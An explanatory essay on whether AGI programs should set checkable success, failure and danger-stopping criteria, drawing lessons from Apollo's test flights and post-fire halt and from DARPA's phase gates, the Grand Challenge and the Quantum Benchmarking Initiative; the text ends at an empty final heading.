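# Should AGI programs carry explicit, checkable success and stopping criteria?

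## What the question means: programs, success criteria and stopping conditions

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade (NASA, *The Decision to Go to the Moon*). By 1970 anyone could tell whether the country had done it. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That mission has no deadline, and no single event would show that OpenAI had fulfilled it.

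Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are spending heavily to build it, but few have said which results would count as success or which would make them stop. The question is whether they should state these criteria in a form that other people could check, and it concerns how to run research as much as it concerns AI.

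### The basic terms

An AGI program is an organised, funded effort whose stated aim is to build AGI. OpenAI runs one. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), listed three current goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Only the first has even a loose date. The company believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research alongside its own staff.

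OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. A frontier lab that never set out to build AGI would not be an AGI program, however capable its models were.

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical and much intellectual work is unpaid, so a system could meet this definition but fail one based on intellectual work, or the reverse. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The definitions vary partly because some people want to build advanced AI, while others want to study its effects or regulate it. A definition that is good enough to guide research may not be useful for deciding whether the research has succeeded.

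A charter is the document in which an organisation states its mission and the promises that go with it. An organisation can later change the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

A success criterion is a statement, made in advance, of the result that would count as achieving the aim. A stopping condition is the same kind of statement about the result that would end or halt the work. The timing matters because if a lab looks at its newest model and only then decides that this is what it meant by AGI, nobody can say whether the model passed.

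### Three grounds for stopping

A program can stop because it has reached its aim, because it cannot reach it, or because the work has become too dangerous. A builder adding a second storey to a house might stop because the storey is finished, because the foundations turn out to be too weak, or because he has found asbestos in the ceiling.

Each ground for stopping needs its own kind of evidence. To stop at success, a program needs a success criterion. To stop at failure, it needs a limit, such as a date, a sum of money or a run of bad results, after which the people in charge agree to give up. Without a limit, they can always say that the next attempt may work. To stop because of danger, it needs a measure of harm, or of the abilities that could lead to harm. Such a measure may show little about how close the program is to its aim.

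The capabilities that would make an AGI program successful can also make it dangerous. A model that can do most of a programmer's job can probably also find security holes in other people's programs. A lab could therefore reach its danger limit well before its goal, or at the same time, so it would need to write down both.

A stop for success or failure is normally final, but a stop for danger is usually temporary and needs a restart condition, which states what must be shown before work may resume. On the building site, work resumes when a licensed inspector certifies that the air is clear. If nobody has set a restart condition in advance, the halt may end when money or patience runs out, whether or not the hazard has passed. It may also drag on because nobody can say what would be enough to lift it. Managers who fear a long halt then have a reason never to call one.

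OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training that year. The largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold afterward so that staff could first validate safeguards on smaller runs and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as their makers intend. This is a rough restart condition, because the company did not say how much evidence would be enough.

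### Where in a lab's work a stop could fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. They collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from that data, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers can follow its progress through scores such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Then they combine it with other software, such as a chat interface and content filters, and deploy it to their own staff, to customers or to the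 public. They continue to monitor and update it after deployment.

Labs work toward meeting success criteria of a kind for each model, but they usually have none for the program as a whole.

A program could stop at any of these stages, with different effects. Stopping before pre-training saves the most money, as developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But there is no model to test yet, so the decision has to rest on forecasts. During post-training, the lab can test the model. OpenAI's 2026 pause came at this stage, during reinforcement learning. Stopping just before release keeps the model from the public, though the lab's own staff may have been using it for some time. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download.

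Labs have written some of these stopping conditions into safety frameworks, which are published policies on the capability thresholds a lab watches for and what it will do at each one. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a lab or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only the six from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, so their policies did not bar them from continuing to train a model they had promised not to deploy.

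All these conditions are about danger. METR's list of common elements has no entry for a lab that stops because it has reached its goal or concluded that it can't. OpenAI's charter has an unusual variant, a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The trigger is another project's progress, but the worry is still danger, in this case that a race would leave no time for precautions.

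### Four questions that make a criterion checkable

A criterion is checkable if its wording settles what is measured, what result counts, who decides, and what happens next. Suppose a family hires a builder to put on a new roof, and their contract gets each of these points wrong in turn.

- What is measured? The builder promises "a good, sound roof". The family is thinking of leaks and the builder of straight rows of tiles. Both can claim to be right.
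- What result counts? They agree to run a hose over the roof for an hour. A damp patch the size of a hand appears on the bedroom ceiling, and nobody has settled whether a patch that small is a failure.
- Who decides? They change the wording so that no water at all may come through. The builder inspects the patch and puts it down to condensation. The family calls it a leak.
- What follows? They bring in an independent surveyor, who finds a leak. By now the builder has had his money, and he has no duty under the contract to come back.

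A contract can be short and still work. The surveyor runs a hose over the roof for an hour, and the family withholds a fifth of the price until the roof passes this test without leaking.

The same questions apply to a lab's promises. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to make sure that serious alignment, safety or societal problems are "sufficiently solved" before it goes further (Altman, 2026). This comes close to a stopping condition. Its clearest part is the consequence, which is that work should wait until the problems are solved. But it includes no measure for any of the problems, no result that would count as "sufficiently solved", and no party with the final decision. Altman was writing a statement of principles, which nobody should expect to be as precise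 as a contract, and in the same text he keeps the company free to change its positions as it learns more. Still, an outsider could not use the sentence to show that OpenAI ought to have stopped on a given day.

Answering three of the four questions brings less than three quarters of the benefit, because a party that wants to continue can use whichever question is left open to justify doing so. The first two are mostly technical, and a lab can settle them alone by choosing a test and a score. The other two concern power, since they determine whether anyone outside the lab can call a halt and whether the lab loses anything by halting.

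A checkable criterion can also be the wrong one. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Anyone with a machine's specifications could check it against that number. But as computers got faster, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* treats the episode as a case of "governance misspecification", in which the wording of a rule no longer serves its purpose. The four questions do not cover this problem, so someone also has to ask whether the criterion still measures what matters.

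### Missions and capacity

Some programs reasonably have no end point. A mission-defined program exists to reach one stated result, usually by a date. A capacity-building program exists to increase a general ability, such as skills, tools or computing power, with no single end result. Programs fall on a range between these two types, with Apollo close to the first and a national scheme to train more engineers close to the second. In between are programs that support a broad field for years but divide the work with phase gates, decision points at which a project continues only if it has achieved stated results. Capacity-building programs can have targets too. A training scheme can promise ten thousand engineers by a certain year, but it will probably continue after reaching that number.

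The economist Henry Ergas drew a similar and better-known distinction in *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), which compared the technology policies of seven industrialised countries. He called policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and France mission-oriented, because it sought radical innovations that would serve "clearly set out goals of national importance". A few agencies made the decisions, and much of the money went to a few large firms, often for defence. Policy in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden was diffusion-oriented. It spread technical ability throughout industry by means of apprenticeships, common standards and cooperative research, and central government seldom set specific technological objectives. Japan's policy combined elements of both. In 1981 defence took 54% of the American government's research spending, compared with 9% in Germany.

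Ergas classified countries and admitted that his classes overlap. Cantner and Pyka (1999), in *Classifying Technology Policy from an Evolutionary Perspective*, thought the method too crude. Germany, for example, was backing the Transrapid, a magnetic levitation train, which was plainly a mission. They proposed to judge each policy measure separately, by how specific its technological target is and how far it stands from the market. That is nearer to a range of programs, but a specific target is still different from an end result. Nuclear fusion is their example of a specific technology far from the market, and a government can fund fusion research for decades without stating what would end the funding. Capacity-building also differs from diffusion, which spreads ability among many firms, because a single lab that buys more and more computing power is building capacity for itself.

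Ergas's observations about how projects end are more directly relevant to AGI programs than his classes are. British agencies were reluctant to end failed projects, particularly when a domestic supplier might go out of business. French agencies were more willing to wind down failed projects, but agencies that succeeded tended to create new missions for themselves, often in fields they were badly suited to. He called this the "Frankenstein" effect, and in several cases a success in one period led to a failure in the next. In the United States, congressional scrutiny created strong pressure to end unsuccessful civilian projects, including a supersonic airliner and a synthetic fuels program. It worked less well on military projects, which could run on too long, and it may have ended some civilian projects too early.

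These are broad judgements about whole countries, but they suggest that a clear goal is not enough to make an organisation stop, whether it has succeeded or failed, and that it helps if someone outside the organisation controls its money.

AGI programs are hard to place on the range. "Build AGI" sounds like a mission, but Altman and Pachocki describe a company that began with research toward AGI, then became a product company, and now sees its central task as making advanced AI abundant, affordable and useful to everyone. That task has no obvious end. If an AGI program is a mission, outsiders can fairly ask what would count as completing it. If it is closer to capacity-building, a completion criterion may be the wrong thing to ask for, though a limit on danger makes sense in either case.

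## Apollo: one goal, one deadline and a sequence of test flights

Apollo is the standard example of a mission-defined program. Kennedy stated its goal in one sentence, and NASA met it eight years later. To get there, NASA had to turn that sentence into tests that a crew or a rocket could pass or fail. It also had to stop crewed flights for more than a year and a half after three astronauts died.

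### Kennedy's goal and the four questions

Apollo's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back alive. A flight around the Moon would not count, and neither would a landing that killed the crew. The deadline was slightly less exact. "Before this decade is out" could have meant the end of 1969 or, for people who count decades from year one, the end of 1970. NASA worked to the earlier date.

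Kennedy named no one to judge whether the goal had been met, and he hardly needed to, since the whole world would follow the landing. But what the public could see depended on decisions inside NASA. To save weight, engineers repeatedly took the television camera out of the spacecraft. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history on the website Apollo Explorer, quotes a 1964 plea for the camera by William Lee, an engineer in the Houston Apollo office. He conceded that it had little engineering value, but argued that people everywhere would be waiting to learn whether the landing had succeeded. The camera flew on every crewed Apollo mission.

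Apollo's goal was weakest on when to stop. Kennedy asked for $531 million for the first year and expected to need another seven to nine billion over the next five. According to NASA, he told Congress that going only half way would be worse than not going at all, and that it should decide that year whether it was prepared to bear the cost. This gave Congress a clear choice at the start but no rule for stopping later. In 1963 an internal study put the odds of a landing by the end of the decade at about 1 in 10, as Invention & Technology's *Fire in the Cockpit!* recounts. Kennedy had not said what odds would be too low, and NASA continued the program.

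### Breaking the landing into tests

Under the plan NASA chose in 1962, a small lander would separate from the main ship in orbit around the Moon, go down to the surface, then come back up and rejoin it. Nobody had ever brought two spacecraft together in this way. Project Gemini, a series of two-man flights in Earth orbit, had to show that this was possible, and that astronauts could work outside their craft and stay in space as long as a Moon trip would take.

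Gemini VI-A met Gemini VII in orbit in December 1965, during Gemini VII's two-week flight. Gemini VIII made the first docking, with an uncrewed target vehicle, in March 1966. Less than half an hour later, the joined craft began to spin. The crew undocked, but their craft then spun once per second, and Neil Armstrong had to steady it with thrusters reserved for re-entry. *Chariots for Apollo* describes how mission rules required a crew to land as soon as possible after firing those thrusters, so the astronauts came down in the Pacific instead of the Atlantic. Because of the rule, nobody had to argue during the emergency about whether the rest of the flight was worth the risk.

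Apollo planners adopted a lettered sequence of mission types in late 1967. The command module was the cabin for the three astronauts, and the lunar module was the lander.

| Type | What the flight had to test | Flown as |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn V rocket and command module, no crew | Apollo 4 and 6 |
| B | Lunar module, no crew | Apollo 5 |
| C | Command module with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 7, October 1968 |
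| D | Both craft with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 9, March 1969 |
| E | Both craft in high Earth orbit | Not flown |
| F | Both craft in lunar orbit, no landing | Apollo 10, May 1969 |
| G | Landing | Apollo 11, July 1969 |

Each flight had written objectives. One early test flight of the Saturn I rocket had to put 17,690 kilograms into orbit, and Solar Views' *Saturn-Apollo Flights (Saturn I)* lists this as achieved. Apollo 7 had to demonstrate that the command module, crew and ground support facilities performed properly, and that the craft could carry out a rendezvous. The program director, General Samuel Phillips, expected to meet these objectives within three days, although the flight could last up to eleven.

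NASA held reviews before each launch. In May 1968 the last of three acceptance sessions for the Apollo 7 spacecraft found nothing that should prevent a launch, and the manufacturer fixed 13 small deficiencies before shipping it. A flight readiness review followed on 20 September, and senior managers from headquarters and the three crewed-flight centres held another on 3 October, according to Apollo Explorer's chronology of the program. The reviewers came from NASA and its contractors, so they were judging their own work, but they also stood to lose what they had spent their careers on if they made a mistake.

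NASA also set numerical targets. The best known came from Robert Gilruth, director of the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. A colleague wanted to limit the risk of an astronaut's death to one in a million, which engineers thought would delay the program by years. According to the magazine article *Perils of space*, Gilruth instead proposed "three nines", a 999 in 1,000 chance of success.

Apollo's eleven crewed flights were too few to check this figure. If the true risk of losing a crew had been ten times higher, at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance that all eleven crews would survive would still have been about 90% (0.99 to the eleventh power). The target was useful mainly to designers, who analysed how each part might fail and decided where the spacecraft needed a backup.

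### Deciding during a flight

In June 1966 the Apollo planner Owen Maynard divided a single lunar flight into nine "plateaus", such as Earth orbit, lunar orbit and the stay on the surface. Each plateau ended with a phase gate, at which the flight team would assess the spacecraft and then continue, wait or switch to an alternative mission prepared in advance.

Controllers called the decision to continue "go/no go". After a landing, "go" might have sounded like an order to leave, so Bill Tindall, who coordinated mission techniques, suggested "stay/no stay". The command module pilot carried 18 two-page checklists for rescuing the lander.

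The rules left room for judgement where a mistake would not be fatal. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that planners worried about making the rules so narrow that no crew could land. They asked whether the pilots had to recognise exact landmarks on the way down, and decided to let the crew choose between going home, trying again on the next orbit, and landing somewhere else. But they wanted tight limits on how far the lander could stray from its path, because beyond a certain distance the command module could not reach it.

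### The fire and the halt

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the launch of Apollo 204, now better known as Apollo 1, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at more than normal air pressure, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. A fire broke out and killed all three. Nobody in charge had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

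On 1 February NASA's Houston centre told contractors to stop all tests with people in concentrated oxygen, and only its director could grant a waiver. Two days later George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, postponed crewed flights indefinitely. Uncrewed flights were to go ahead, according to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology on Apollo Explorer. The halt was therefore partial, like OpenAI's in 2026, and it followed a disaster that a limit set in advance might have prevented.

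NASA and contractor staff were supposed to complete and sign a list of matters to settle before that day's test. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* records that they went ahead on an oral agreement instead. The board did not conclude that signing the list would have prevented the fire. But the episode shows that people can agree to ignore any stopping condition unless someone has both the authority and the will to stop them.

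The board reported in April 1967, and its recommendations served as restart conditions. Some were checkable. For example, NASA had to establish the fire safety of the rebuilt cabin by testing a full-scale mock-up. Others were much vaguer, such as a call for "every effort" to clarify who was responsible for what.

The fire led to 137 changes to the spacecraft. NASA and the manufacturer, North American Aviation, strictly limited flammable material in the cabin, fitted a quick-opening hatch and added an emergency oxygen supply. NASA also set up an Office of Flight Safety independent of the program office. In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wrote that no crew would fly until the astronauts were completely satisfied.

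Apollo 7 took off on 11 October 1968, just over twenty months after the fire. Nobody had fixed the length of the halt in advance. In May 1967 Mueller expected to fly in about March 1968, but the redesign proved much larger than NASA had first estimated. The Senate committee found no fault with the delay. By May 1967 the estimated cost of Apollo had risen from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, a fairly modest increase of about 2%, mostly because of the longer schedule.

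NASA made the decision to resume and had supplied six of the review board's eight members. *Moonport*, another NASA history on Apollo Explorer, recounts that members of Congress objected to the lack of investigators from outside government, although the Senate committee judged the board's work objective.

Congress controlled the money, but it relied on NASA to tell it about problems. Late in 1965 Phillips had sent North American a harsh review of its management, and NASA had not told the committee. Senator Walter Mondale complained that the agency gave Congress too much engineering detail and too little information about policy and management. Two other senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, proposed specific triggers for reporting. For instance, NASA would have to tell Congress promptly about any contract over $20 million that was heading for a 15% cost overrun, or whose contractor had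 missed major deadlines more than five times in a year. The proposal would not itself have halted any work, but it would have made it harder to withhold information about problems from Congress, which had the power to do so.

### What the deadline did

*Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that critics asked whether the end-of-decade goal was pushing Apollo out of control. The Review Board did not include schedule pressure in its findings. The Senate committee instead blamed overconfidence, which it thought had grown out of years of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen.

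Some of the evidence suggests haste. Test staff got 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the fire and four more pages that morning. The board found that the revisions did not contribute to the accident, although they came too late for staff to learn them properly. The deadline may have made people less careful, but the inquiries did not show that it caused the fire.

The Senate committee defended the date as a management tool and said that without it the program would have needed "more and more time and more and more money". It also wanted NASA to put safety first, even if that meant missing the date. Brooke and Percy went further and called the goal "more incentive than directive". They thought a landing in the 1970s would have been no disaster.

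The deadline changed the order of the flights. By August 1968 NASA knew that the first lunar module meant for a crew would not be ready that year. George Low, who managed the spacecraft program in Houston, proposed sending a command module to orbit the Moon without a lunar module. He told colleagues that a December flight might be the only way to meet the deadline. At a meeting on 14 August the deputy administrator, Thomas Paine, asked everyone for their views, and nobody opposed the plan. Low made the flight conditional on the success of Apollo 7.

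NASA kept to this condition. Phillips recommended the lunar flight in November, after Apollo 7 had returned, and the agency's head accepted on 18 November, according to American Spacecraft, a website that reproduces his memorandum. Apollo 8 left for the Moon on 21 December. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that, in the meantime, NASA had planned for lunar orbit while describing the mission as Earth-orbital. Insiders knew the condition, but the public could not have checked whether NASA was keeping to it.

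Kennedy chose a Moon landing because he wanted a contest with the Soviet Union that the United States had a good chance of winning. The deadline did not start that race, so Apollo is poor evidence for the claim that a finish line encourages racing.

### After the landing

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and its crew returned safely four days later, five months before Kennedy's deadline. His goal did not require NASA to stop there, and the agency made five more successful landings, the last in December 1972.

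NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970. Its spending had been falling since the mid-1960s, well before the first landing. For fiscal year 1968, Congress gave NASA $511 million less than it had requested, but only $50 million of the cut fell on Apollo. The government's Budget Bureau had already cut funding for Apollo Applications, a follow-on program that was to use Apollo hardware for other missions, according to American Spacecraft's *Moving toward Operations*. Politicians and budget officials largely protected the stated goal but were much less generous with what came after it. The success criterion could not end the program by itself, but it meant that NASA needed a new argument for funding once it had met the goal.

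An AGI program could copy only some of this. In 1961 the Senate committee already considered a Moon landing technically feasible, and engineers knew enough physics to list most of the steps needed to get there. They still had open questions, such as whether the lunar surface would support a lander, which the uncrewed Surveyor I helped answer in June 1966. AI researchers have no comparable list of steps to AGI, and they disagree about what the final step would be.

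Apollo and AGI programs also differ in their dangers. Apollo's main risk fell on a few astronauts, who had a say in the decisions, and making the spacecraft safer also made the mission more likely to succeed. At a frontier lab, the same abilities can make a model both successful and dangerous, so passing the next test may be a reason to stop.

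## DARPA: fixed-term programs with tests between phases

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, often pays for work that may turn out to be impossible, whereas Apollo's engineers knew most of the steps to the Moon before they started. DARPA runs many programs at once and gives each a goal, a budget and an end date.

### How a program works

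DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays companies, universities and government labs to do the research, and about a hundred program managers oversee the work. Windham and Van Atta explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about the agency, that these managers usually join for three to five years and that none is permanent. A manager proposes a program, persuades senior officials to fund it, chooses the teams and supervises them. A typical program has specific technical objectives, costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years. The manager often funds several teams to test different ideas.

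Managers' short terms probably make it easier to end a program. Someone who will leave in four years can't spend a career protecting a pet project, and a successor has less reason to defend it. But a manager may leave before the final results come in, and someone else will have to answer for them.

In DARPA's stealth aircraft program of the 1970s, competing teams worked toward a demanding target. Cheney and Van Atta recount in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that DARPA asked aircraft makers how they would make a plane much harder for radar to detect. Most proposed slight reductions in detectability, but DARPA wanted a roughly tenfold reduction. It paid several firms for studies and let Lockheed join at its own expense. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed won the sole contract for the next phase, and its test aircraft flew successfully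 in 1977.

George Heilmeier, the director of DARPA, had also refused to build a test aircraft unless the Air Force backed the project. The Air Force saw little use for such a plane and agreed only on condition that the money would not come from its existing programs. Heilmeier's condition guarded against a program meeting all its technical targets but producing something nobody wanted.

### The Heilmeier Catechism

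Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, also wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a program. Managers still have to answer them to get approval. In slightly shortened form, the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
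4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What is the price?
7. How many months or years does the work need?
8. What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?

To answer the last question, a manager has to turn the program's aim into tests before the money arrives. For example, the test for a program to make aircraft harder to detect could be a tenfold cut in what radar picks up. The mid-term exam matters most for stopping because the agency can still save money by ending the program then. By the final exam the agency has spent the budget, and a bad result can only influence what it funds next.

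The question covers what to measure and what result counts as success, but not who judges the results or what happens to a program that fails. At DARPA, that depends on who controls the money. The manager supervises the teams and can cut off a team's funding, while office directors and the agency's director supervise the manager. So in most programs, the person who proposed the work is the first to judge its results. None of the eight questions requires the manager to name a result that would end the program.

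### The Grand Challenge

In 2004 DARPA set a test that anyone could understand. It offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle most quickly completed a desert course of about 150 miles between California and Nevada. DARPA reports that none of the 15 finalists completed the route on 13 March, so no team won the prize. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles, or about 5% of the course.

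The next day DARPA announced a second race. According to its *Report to Congress* (2006), a senior Pentagon official decided that the first race had shown great promise and authorised a $2 million prize. Of the 195 teams that entered (DARPA, 2014), 23 reached the final on 8 October 2005. The course was 132 miles long, and a vehicle had to finish it in under ten hours to qualify for the prize.

| | 2004 | 2005 |
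|---|---|---|
| Course | About 150 miles | 132 miles |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 |
| Finished the course | 0 | 5 |
| Finished within ten hours | 0 | 4 |
| Best result | 7.32 miles | Full course in 6 hours 53 minutes |

Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. All but one of the 23 finalists travelled farther than the best vehicle of 2004. TerraMax, a truck, finished in 12 hours 51 minutes, which was too slow to qualify for the prize.

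The race met all four conditions for a checkable criterion. DARPA measured time over a set course, required a finish within ten hours, judged the result itself and paid the winner. But it had not said how many failed races would make it give up. That was probably fortunate, because a rule that ended the effort if no vehicle covered a tenth of the course would have stopped it 19 months before five vehicles finished. DARPA also had less need of a limit than a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on each attempt, because an unclaimed prize costs almost nothing.

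A desert track is also much easier to drive than a city street, so success in 2005 did not mean that driverless cars were ready for use. DARPA acknowledged this by holding a harder competition, the Urban Challenge, in 2007.

### Making "a useful quantum computer" checkable

A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. Companies have built machines with more than a thousand qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. But qubits are prone to errors, and nobody has yet built a machine that corrects enough errors to be worth its price. Each company can also choose its own definition of "useful".

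DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It defines a useful, or "utility-scale", machine as one whose "computational value exceeds its cost". For example, a machine that cost $1 billion to build and run would pass if its calculations were worth $1.2 billion to the people who used them, but fail if they were worth $900 million.

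DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024) says that the agency generally thinks of value in dollars and expects each company to explain how it would calculate the figure. The companies therefore help design the measure used to judge them, although DARPA's experts examine it. The calculation is also hard. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for new applicants, acknowledges that for most proposed uses nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best ordinary methods.

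A company goes through three stages, and DARPA looks harder at its plans in each one.

| Stage | Usual length | What the company must provide | Most DARPA will pay | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | A plausible concept for the machine | $1 million | 2 |
| B | About 12 months | A research plan, its risks, and prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
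| C | Varies; about 36 months | Evidence that the machine can work as designed | $300 million | 6 |

During Stage A, a company can earn up to $150,000 for a first meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for a final report. It earns each payment by delivering a report. DARPA then makes the more important decision of whether to offer a contract for the next stage, which the call for applicants leaves to "the government's discretion".

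About 200 experts from government laboratories and research centres do the testing. They keep their usual employers and have no financial stake in the outcome, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans 'major expansion' of quantum computing push next month* (2025). Joe Altepeter, then the program manager and a self-described quantum skeptic, said that in Stage C the experts would work in the companies' labs and test some components in their own. This is a stronger arrangement than Apollo's, where reviewers from NASA and its contractors judged their own work.

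The final test, in Stage C, is less exact than the definition. DARPA does not expect anyone to build the full machine during this stage. The stage ends when DARPA and the company agree that the company is ready to finalise its design and start manufacturing, because the main risks have been "sufficiently reduced". Sam Altman used similar wording when he wrote that OpenAI might have to wait until safety problems were "sufficiently solved", but in QBI an outside body has to agree, and it does so after testing the parts. The outcome will still be a forecast, though a well-informed one, because only a finished machine can show whether its value exceeds its cost.

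The deadline is also somewhat flexible. One questioner asked whether a company that expected to deliver in 2036 should exaggerate, apply honestly or not apply. DARPA recommended that the company describe what it would build by 2036, what it would have achieved by 2033 and what might speed up the work.

DARPA has turned a vague ambition for quantum computing into a definition, a date and a series of evaluations by people who do not work for the companies. It could do this because engineers can assess the parts of a quantum computer separately and compare the machine's value with its cost.

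### How often the gates stop anything

In the pilot for QBI, DARPA dropped two of the four companies, Atom Computing and QC82. Altepeter told Breaking Defense that he had not expected anybody to reach the last stage. The other two companies, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, went straight into Stage C of the larger initiative.

Atom Computing already had a working machine when DARPA assessed it. During the assessment, the company announced an array of 1,180 qubits, among the largest at the time, according to Ivezic (2026) in *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*. The array was not enough to pass, because DARPA was judging whether the company had a fast and little-studied route to a useful machine. Companies that fail may apply again, and Atom Computing did. It entered Stage C in October 2026 with Diraq, IBM and IonQ, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *DARPA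 picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*.

The number of companies that have failed in QBI itself is harder to determine. Ivezic counts 18 in the first Stage A group, while Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push*, counts 16 plus the two from the pilot. Eleven companies entered Stage B in November 2025, which leaves five to seven that did not. Some of those may have been on a later schedule. DARPA removes a company from its public list when the company completes a stage and restores it only after signing the next contract, so a company missing from the list has not necessarily failed. All eleven companies that entered Stage B were still on the list in October 2026, four of them in Stage C.

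Altepeter said DARPA was "definitely trying to eliminate companies" and worried that it could not eliminate as many as he had expected. He was planning for a program of $1 billion or more and thought the money might run out if too many companies qualified. Six companies at the Stage C maximum would cost $1.8 billion, although DARPA may agree to pay some of them much less. If DARPA drops a company for lack of money, outsiders may have trouble telling this from a technical failure.

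A company that fails a test between stages loses DARPA's funding but can continue its work with other money. Every company needs other money in Stage C, because DARPA will cover at most half of what it spends each year on developing its machine. This seriously limits QBI as a model for stopping AI development, since an outside examiner who can only withhold a grant cannot halt a lab that has investors.

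Companies can also use their place in the program as advertising. In June 2026 the physicist Henry Legg argued in *Nature* that Microsoft had not demonstrated the basic physics its design depends on. Chetan Nayak of Microsoft defended the work partly by pointing out that DARPA had moved the company into the final phase. Ivezic objects that this confuses entering the final phase with passing it. DARPA's testers are not allowed to publish a company's confidential information, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded them.

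Evidence about the rest of the agency is mostly reputation. Cheney and Van Atta note that writers on DARPA's management credit it with a clear willingness to end projects that perform badly, but their own research on nine programs set out to examine how programs begin, not how they end. They also warn that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, so well-known programs may be unusual. Other American agencies have copied the model, including ARPA-E for energy research.

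Two of the failures that Windham and Van Atta describe suggest that gates do not work when the people with the power to stop a program cannot see what it is doing, or when large-scale spending begins before the technology is ready. Project AGILE supported American forces in Vietnam and elsewhere for about a decade. DARPA's deputy director ran it as a private covert operation, and the agency's directors knew little about it. Future Combat System, an attempt to use robots in ground combat, began at DARPA in partnership with the Army. The Army rushed it into full-scale procurement, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled it only after the government had spent about $20 billion.

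### Whether gates favour safe work

Critics argue that strict gates encourage incremental research. A team that has to reach a numerical target within 18 months to keep its funding will be tempted to use a method it already understands. A manager who wants the program to succeed will be tempted to set a target the team can reach. The team can then pass every test without discovering anything surprising.

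A badly chosen measure makes this worse. Altepeter gave the example of judging a space program by the greatest altitude anyone has reached. By that measure, a fraud with a ladder would beat engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground. QBI therefore examines each company's whole route to a useful machine rather than tracking small improvements to existing ones.

DARPA's defenders reply that its targets are too ambitious for incremental work to meet. The stealth program supports this claim, since the firms that offered slightly better designs did not get far. Defenders also point out that DARPA spreads its money over many programs, and often over several teams within each one. Windham and Van Atta describe this as a portfolio in which the agency accepts that some research will fail. A manager can set a hard test more comfortably if one failure will not ruin the agency.

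The reply is convincing where somebody can name an ambitious target in advance. It is weaker for exploratory research, where nobody yet knows what to measure, and some critics of fixed objectives take the argument much further. Official statements of ambition do not settle the matter either. DARPA's calls for proposals exclude "evolutionary improvements", but the agency told QBI applicants that this was standard language and that anyone who believed they could build a useful quantum computer by 2033 had already met the requirement.

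An AI company with one central aim also has less room for failure than an agency with dozens of programs, so it may be more tempted to set itself easy tests. But the criticism applies mainly to gates that measure progress, since a gate meant to limit danger is partly intended to make researchers more cautious.

### The agency has no final exam

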